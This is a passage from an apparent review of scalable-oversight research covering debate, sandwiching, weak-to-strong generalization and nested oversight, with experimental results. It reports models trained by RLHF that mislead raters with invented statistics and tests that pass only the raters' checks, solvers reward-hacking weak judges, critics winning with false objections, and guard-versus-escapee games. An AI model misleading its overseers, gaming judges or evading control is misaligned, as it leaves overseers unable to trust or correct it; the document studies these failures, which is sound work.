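Guan and colleagues use another advantage that overseers have over AI systems, the ability to restore a model to an earlier state. They consider a computation that relies on many black-box judgements, such as deciding from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. The system first settles on a full set of claimed judgements and a record of how the answer follows from them. The overseer asks about one item, rewinds the system to just after this step, and asks about another. The system cannot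 adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first.

This works only if the conclusion would stay the same after changes to a small fraction of the judgements. If it would stay the same after changes to up to 1 per cent of them, a false conclusion requires more than 1 per cent of the claimed judgements to be wrong. An overseer who checks 300 at random then has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. In a test with a simple image classifier as the black box, the overseer typically consulted it about 76 times, even when the full computation would have consulted it 67 million times.

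Guan and colleagues also have the overseer read an exact description of the whole computation in advance. Few people could write one for a question such as whether a merger is wise. The guarantee also fails if the system can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't rewind, so the method depends on secure containment.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Debate is one of several ways to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues proposed another, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person divides a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers train the system to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with harder questions. Irving and colleagues point out that debate and this recursive process correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE.

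Amplification and debate differ mainly in who looks for the weak point. In the basic form of amplification, a person or a model trained to imitate one chooses the subquestions, and may miss the one that would expose a mistake. In debate, an opponent with a reason to find the mistake chooses them, which can also make debate shorter. For example, a person who can compare only two holidays at a time needs about ten levels of subquestions to find the best of 1,000, but a debater can win by naming one better than the opponent's choice.

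In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, developers first train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided, then use those assistants to help people judge a harder task. To evaluate a new aircraft, for instance, a person might use one assistant to check the wing's strength and another to check the fuel consumption. Obfuscation is still a danger when the evaluation is divided this way, because every assistant could report a small chance of a fatal flaw in its part and nobody could tell whether the aircraft has one.

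### Judges and debaters outside the theorems

The theorems assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. A majority vote among several judges can correct random mistakes but, as with several oracles, not a mistake they all share, and a dishonest debater would have a reason to steer the debate towards such a mistake. In the dispute about 1,024 numbers, if the judge always misreads one smudged 47 as 147, Alice can put her whole lie there and win every time. A judge who is wrong about one question in a thousand may therefore face that question in far more than one debate in a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves open.

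Many questions also have no formal answer for the theorems to refer to. For example, reasonable people may disagree about whether a city should close a road to cars even after hearing every argument. Researchers can define the right answer as whatever a particular person would conclude after unlimited reflection, but nobody can look up that conclusion to check the result of a debate. Barnes and Christiano had their debaters argue about which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true. This avoids some quibbles about language, but the judge still needs a standard for "better".

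Finally, training may not produce debaters that play well enough. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found, with models as judges, that a critic helps only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues also worry that training could cycle. Two debaters might learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One could then go back to lying and win until the other relearned the skill.

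## Experiments with human judges

The theorems on debate assume that the judge answers the last, simple question correctly. Only experiments can show whether people do. A good experiment needs a machine more capable than its judges, and also someone who knows whether the judges were right.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to test whether people can oversee a model more capable than they are, known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but not as well as experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it or train it, but they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. When they think they have succeeded, the experts grade the work. If the grade is poor, the researchers try another method. They hope to find one reliable enough to use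 without expert grading, because no expert could grade a model that outperforms everyone.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, in which known answers took the place of experts. One group answered exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Everyone answered 100 questions with help from an unreliable chatbot and another 100 without it.

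| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

These scores come from only four people per task. Each group originally had five, but one person in each did better alone than the model did. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. This fits the design, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone overseeing a system more capable than any expert would not have that feedback.

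It is also unclear how much overseeing the participants did. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise believing the model.

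Suppose you know the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions. Guessing the other 60 gives you about 55 right answers. If you instead use the answers of a model that gets 60 per cent of those 60 questions right, you get 76, without catching any of its mistakes. These figures are close to the real ones for the exam questions. The strategy no longer beats the model alone once the model knows everything you know.

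It explains the story questions less well, because participants did check those answers by asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking for it in the text.

### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments on debate used similar stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading questions together with short arguments for opposing answers. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, with either one round or two. But Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate did help human judges.

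The most important difference is probably that only the debaters could read the story in the later experiments, so each debater could supply facts that the judge had no other way of getting. The later debates were also longer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that most of the positive results for debate come from experiments that hide reference material from the judge.

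The results also depend on what debate is compared with. Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the researchers assign the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. A real adviser is usually right more often, so believing it is a much better strategy.

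Khan and colleagues also varied the consultant's strength. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, whereas more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This is some of the better evidence for giving the adviser an opponent, because it shows what happens as the adviser improves. But the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story, and either side could supply the part they were missing.

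### Critics and checkable answers

Other researchers trained models to help people find mistakes. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of answers, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues did the same for computer code. Both groups found that people noticed more flaws when they had the critiques. The code critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, so people still had to check the critiques.

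In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could check. People working under time pressure also found these solutions easier to check. Training the strong model only to be correct had made its solutions harder to follow. The result is promising for problems that have a short, clear solution. However, some correct answers may have no short explanation, and the experiment did not test whether a model can make every correct answer easy to check.

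A critic is most useful when the mistakes are hard to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that Saunders and colleagues tested their critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but most work on such assistance did not. They also show that ordinary training can produce such errors.

### Training that misleads the raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on raters' choices between answers. Wen and colleagues studied whether a model trained this way gets better at the task or only at winning approval. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone.

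The experiments used two tasks, each with 250 questions. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

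For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from users' comparisons of chatbot replies on a public website. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

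| Training reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, raters approved the outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first case, the raters' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

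Carelessness does not seem to explain the extra mistakes, since raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The increase was statistically significant in all three cases, though only just for the programs (p = 0.049), which had ten raters.

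Training made the models' errors harder to detect. Before training, the reading model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed others. One of these passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program. Raters approved the worse program because the better one failed the first test they tried.

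When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of human approval, the model improved at the task and misled raters far less often, so the original reward had caused the problem. Developers should therefore reward correctness directly when they can measure it, but they rely on human approval mostly because they lack such a measure.

These models had about seven billion parameters, which was small by the standards of 2024 and is very small by those of 2026. The time limits were also tight, and raters with an hour might have caught most of the errors. But the raters were almost certainly more capable than the models that misled them. This failure can occur without a wide intelligence gap if a model can earn reward by seeming right.

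### Judges who know what the model thinks

Someone who asks an AI system for advice usually knows what it recommends before checking it. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on how this affects their checking. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that few people know. In both experiments the model was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

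In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, then chatted with the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 68 to 74). They would have done better by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, as in a one-round debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, though those who read them did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

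The second experiment gave the judges more favourable conditions. Each of 106 freelancers received 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the model whose answer they were checking. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without it (p = 0.19). Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have produced a better result.

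After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. A person who checks five claims in a long answer and finds that four are true may feel reassured, even if the question depends on the fifth.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any answer from a model. They averaged 73 per cent too, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to prove that seeing the model's answer did harm, but there is little sign that it helped much. Overseers may benefit from forming an opinion before looking at the machine's.

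The first experiment also shows how people detect a model's errors. In 72 conversations, the person ended with the right answer although the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions works less well against a model that makes fewer of them, as Wen and colleagues' trained reading model did.

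### Debate on specialist questions

A more recent paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested debate without hiding any text. Across five experiments, people made 507 judgements about claims concerning ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a claim before the debate and again after it.

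The proportion of judges who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In the comparison group, where a single model argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions, the proportion did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

The improvement looks less impressive when compared with guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. The 95 per cent interval around the final score runs from roughly 47 to 67 per cent, so the score is not clearly better than guessing. Because the group started below 50 per cent, judges who forgot their first answers and guessed again would also have improved on average.

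Other judges in the study read a debate before discussing it in a group. When Carro and colleagues pooled them with the first group, 61.3 per cent were right after the debate, a result that is harder to attribute to chance. Among judges who were at least 85 per cent confident, 75 per cent were right, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Combining individual verdicts and giving confident judges more weight worked better, raising group accuracy from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it (p = 0.028).

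Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helped judges answer a related question. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s, then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6 per cent before the debate to 58.4 per cent after it, with an interval of 49 to 67 per cent, but the result was not statistically significant.

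Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over, because judges scored about the same on related questions as on the debated ones. But their interval for the difference between the two scores runs from 15 percentage points worse to 13 better. That is too wide to establish that the benefit carried over, particularly when the benefit was only about 16 points.

Weaker AI judges did not improve consistently in the same study. The study is modest evidence that debate helps human judges, though people could often answer its questions by spending a few minutes with an encyclopedia.

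### When AI out-argues experts

Debate depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. If persuasive skill matters more than truth, a much more skilled debater can mislead the judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of skilled human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

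The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned bonuses for doing well. Each then tried to change a stranger's mind in a text conversation. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 6.1).

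Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They gained an average of one point, which was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did, measured against a control conversation.

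The AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write replies about as long as the debaters'. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6).

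This was a gap in speed and volume, and the researchers closed it by slowing the machine down. An overseer could do the same by limiting how much a system writes and how fast. But the system would still argue as well as a coached champion debater. People also had trouble telling when it was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought they had been lied to, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

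Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. But this fading doesn't protect an overseer who has to decide on a plan soon after hearing the AI's argument.

These results may not apply directly to oversight. Policy questions often have no right answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The listeners were ordinary survey participants, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. They also heard only one side. In a debate, an equally fast opponent could have challenged the false claims, although the judge would then have had twice as much to read.

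### What kind of gap these experiments create

Most of these experiments give the machine an advantage by depriving the judge of something, such as a text, time or training in the subject. Jiang and colleagues object that withheld information is a poor proxy for a gap in capability. They argue that people can spot an inconsistency more easily than they can make up for a complete lack of knowledge, but a lie too sophisticated for them to reason about can mislead even knowledgeable judges.

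Success in debates about a story the judge hasn't read provides little evidence that debate would help a judge who can't follow a proof. A debater can quote the sentence of the story that settles the question, and the judge will understand it as well as anyone. Another quotation won't help with the proof, because the judge already has every sentence of it.

A gap in information, which these experiments use in place of a gap in intelligence, is not always easier for a judge to overcome. A judge who has never seen the story has no knowledge of it to test the arguments against, while a judge who has all the facts may notice that a conclusion is absurd even without being able to follow the clever argument for it. These experiments might therefore understate how well people would do in some cases. Researchers would need to test both kinds of gap on the same questions to tell in which direction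 the results mislead.

Earlier we suggested a practical test for whether reasoning is beyond the overseer's reach: would more time, more helpers and a library improve the overseer's verdicts? By that test, most of these gaps are of the easier kinds. People with unlimited time answer the story questions correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The ten people who had only a search engine did as well on law and Lojban as those who also had a model's answer. Some of the specialist questions would probably take an expert longer to explain than a 20-minute search allows, but an expert could explain them. The physics debates in which Barnes and Christiano met obfuscated arguments came closer to a gap in reasoning, because nobody could find the mistake even though everybody could read the whole argument.

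Researchers could widen the gap in a sandwiching experiment by choosing weaker judges, but experts would still be able to answer the questions. They could also use problems that people find very hard but whose answers a computer can check.

We can probably learn more about wider gaps from the failures than from the successes. A method that works because the judge can look up a quotation may fail when there is no quotation to look up. But Wen and colleagues' raters accepted wrong programs from a small model even though they were allowed to test the programs, and they would probably do no better with a larger model trained on the same reward.

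## Experiments with weaker models as overseers

The easiest way to get a weaker judge is to use a smaller AI model. Researchers can make the intelligence gap as wide as they like, and check the judge's verdicts by using maths problems with known answers or programs they can run. Models are also much cheaper than people. For their study of debate, Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from models, about 150 times as many as from people. But a small model may make mistakes for different reasons than a person would.

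### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model has to inherit the mistakes of a weak one that trains it. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. The student often did better than its teacher, which is known as weak-to-strong generalization. They measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

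$$\text{share of the gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same large model when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 50 per cent of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would score 60 and recover nothing.

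This is possible because the large model has learned a good deal from pretraining. It may already be able to recognise a favourable film review and need the labels only to identify that as the task.

The results varied a lot between tasks. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the teacher was nearly as large as they were, but almost nothing from the smallest teachers. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This is discouraging because reward modelling is the task most like the one that developers need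 human judgement for.

Burns and colleagues noted two ways their experiment might be easier than the real problem. First, future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's, since they learn from text that people wrote. Second, the large models had probably been trained on many examples of people doing the test tasks well. No such examples exist for tasks that only a superhuman system can do, so a future model's knowledge of those tasks may be harder to bring out with a few labels.

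### Which mistakes the student inherits

Suppose a teacher values houses £10,000 too high on average, and each valuation also has a random error of £20,000 up or down. In thousands of pounds, its errors are +30 and −10, so its average squared error is 500. A student that learns the general pattern will average out the random error but keep the overestimate, so its squared error will be 100. The student's valuations differ from the teacher's by 20 each time, or 400 when squared, which equals the drop in squared error from 500 to 100.

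Researchers call this disagreement between student and teacher the misfit. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a general version of the result:

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}+\varepsilon.$$

The extra term ε disappears when the student's answers match the average answer of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Xu and colleagues do not assume, as earlier proofs did, that averaging two possible students always gives another possible student. That assumption is usually false for the models people use for classification.

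The student therefore has to learn from the teacher's labels, but it improves on the teacher only where it doesn't reproduce them. It can discard random mistakes, but nothing in its training leads it to discard a mistake that the teacher makes every time. This matters for human oversight because many human mistakes are consistent. For example, the raters who checked programs with two or three simple tests would have repeatedly approved the same kind of bad program.

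Training a student model on more of its teacher's labels can make it worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied simple linear models in which the student and teacher had the same design. The student could still outperform the teacher, but only if the number of labels was within a certain range. With too few labels it did not learn the pattern, and with too many it also learned the teacher's random errors. They note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models, where additional labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage even when it was much more capable than its teacher.

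A wider gap also seems to weaken the effect when the student learns to write whole replies. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a teacher of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter teacher averaged 22.8 on two chatbot benchmarks, while the student started at 35.2. After training on the teacher's replies, the student scored 23.4, losing nearly all its lead. When the training also used the confidence reward that had worked well for Burns and colleagues, the student scored 25.3.

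The paper's own method raised the strong model's score to 52.7. It compares the weak model before and after training on preferences, and generates replies that exaggerate the difference. The strong model can then learn what made the weak model's replies better instead of copying their general quality. This is a promising way to use a weak model as a teacher, but it works only if the training improved the weak model in the right direction.

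### Models as judges of debates

Before labelling answers, a weak model can read arguments about them. Researchers have tried this with debate and found much the same pattern as with human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained to win. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

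Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues investigated why some experiments succeed and others fail. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of it acts as critic, saying whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is false. They scored the judge's verdicts by giving equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so that a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

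Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking the solution once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing.

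The gap in ability did not prevent success. In one successful pair, the critic could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5 per cent. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the critics had no reason to mislead anyone.

Jiang and colleagues suspected that arguing to win was part of the problem. In their method, disagreement resolution, two strong models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Either may then change its answer. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer. The researchers compared this method with debate and other methods on 620 expert-level questions.

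| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Weak judge after two separate consultations | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's original answer | 64.6% |

On every question, exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50 per cent. Judges using the debates did no better than that. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed little. When the advisers agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method lets two honest experts settle a disagreement and has a third party approve the result. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally reliable, and warn that both may agree on a wrong answer.

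The advantage reversed with stronger judges, who did about 3 percentage points better with debate. Perhaps a judge has to be able to follow an argument before it benefits from hearing both sides.

### When models don't correct themselves

The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study went from 41 to 58 per cent correct after a debate. The researchers also showed debates on the same topics to models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results.

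| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of the models also started with far more right answers than the people did, so they had far fewer errors for the debate to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma, the smallest model in the table, started with the fewest right answers and lost the most.

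To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13 per cent before the debate to 8 per cent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because a model that still says supersonic airliners never existed after reading the evidence may only be following its instructions, unlike a person who really believes it.

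Discussion among several judges did not reliably help either. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, the corresponding figures were 11 and 28 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Adding more judges made no significant difference. As with several oracles or several markers, the benefit came from differences between the judges.

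### Training against a weaker judge

In the experiments described so far, the debaters were mostly not trained against the judge. Such training gives a model thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can protect a weak judge from being exploited this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

Researchers trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell, because the model was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems.

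In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. At its best, the solver scored 72.6 per cent without a critic and 74.7 per cent with one, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers directly. The critic therefore recovered

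$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The formula is the one Burns and colleagues used, but here it starts from a strong model that had already trained with the judge. The improvement at the peak was only about two percentage points. Keeping that accuracy is probably more valuable, because developers who don't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

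The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The solver started to exploit the judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the difference. Elasky and colleagues found that replies add nothing, but the two results may not conflict, because their debaters did not train against the judge, and replies in the maths experiment also made no difference with the stronger judge.

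The critic won almost every debate until the researchers limited its responses to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment. Kenton and colleagues expect a debater to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, although a short limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They mention similar work by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with false objections.

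Another experiment shows how a weak judge can hold back a strong critic. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

The gap in ability between the solver and the judge was also quite narrow in these experiments. The solver began slightly below the judge's level and, with a critic, reached about eight percentage points above it. The two models had similar designs and training. The result is good evidence that a model can supervise a slightly stronger one on problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that in subjective fields a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

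### Elo ratings for guards

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap widens. They had language models play games between a guard, which tries to keep control, and an opponent, which tries to evade it. Each model received one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent. If those ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

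With equal ratings the chance is 50 per cent. These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to a model's general ability *g*, which they took from a public chatbot ranking, the researchers used the curve with two plateaus that we described earlier:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

The plateaus lie below $g_1$ and above $g_2$. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, the slope α is the number of points of skill a model gains for each point of general ability.

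They checked the curve with a counting game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers, and eventually 21. Once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence can't improve its play, and models' ratings did level off in this way.

The oversight games were more complicated. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In the debate game, the judge is the guard. In the third game, the guard inspects a computer program for a hidden flaw. The fourth simulates an AI company over five months, and another model decides whether the company's AI has escaped. The debate and simulation results were encouraging in one respect, because more intelligent guards did better while more intelligent opponents improved very little. In the programming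 game, general ability helped the opponent more than the guard.

The researchers extended the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the programming game and 9.4 per cent for the company simulation. Debate has by far the highest estimate, but it is barely above the 50 per cent that a judge would achieve by picking a side at random.

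The other estimates depend on how reliable the lines are. In the programming game, even the strongest opponents won barely more than half their games against the weakest guards, so the 10 per cent figure probably relies on extending the lines well beyond the models tested. All the opponents were also role-playing at the researchers' request, and a model that can win a simulated escape might not be able to carry out a real one.

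### Nested oversight

These estimates already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Using more steps makes the gap at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the strongest system is 400 points above the first guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at either role. Suppose also that guarding is easy enough that the two have equal ratings in the game. A single step then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With two steps, each guard faces an opponent only 200 points above it in general ability, so it has a 200-point advantage in the game and wins 76 per cent of the time. Both steps succeed 57.7 per cent of the time.

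If guarding is no easier than evading, the first guard is also 400 points behind in the game. Splitting the gap into two steps leaves each guard 200 points behind. Each then wins only 24 per cent of the time, and both must win for oversight to succeed.

| Number of steps | Guarding is easier by 400 points | Neither role is easier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |

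Nested oversight therefore needs a task in which a guard can beat an equally intelligent opponent. Without that advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail. Even with it, two steps work better than three in this example, and the best result falls far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention, for example, that American regulators want nuclear reactor cores to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

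Developers would also have to repeat the process for later systems. If each round had a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure, their chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven rounds.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, which may be too optimistic. A dishonest model that passes the first inspection becomes the inspector for the next one, and may approve a successor that an honest model would have rejected. The calculation counts the whole process as a failure in that case, but people might not discover the failure.

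### Should AI systems do the overseeing?

Kenton and colleagues think developers could naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, overseers would only face a small gap, like the one in their experiment. Carro and colleagues are more doubtful. They worry about training and monitoring systems that leave people out when the stakes are high, because debate helped people but did not reliably help weaker models.

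Carro and colleagues' figures give some support to using AI overseers. GPT-5.2 was right 85 per cent of the time before reading anything, while people were right 58 per cent of the time after a debate. The model was therefore the better choice for someone who only wanted correct answers to those questions. An AI overseer can also read every action a system takes, which no group of people could do.

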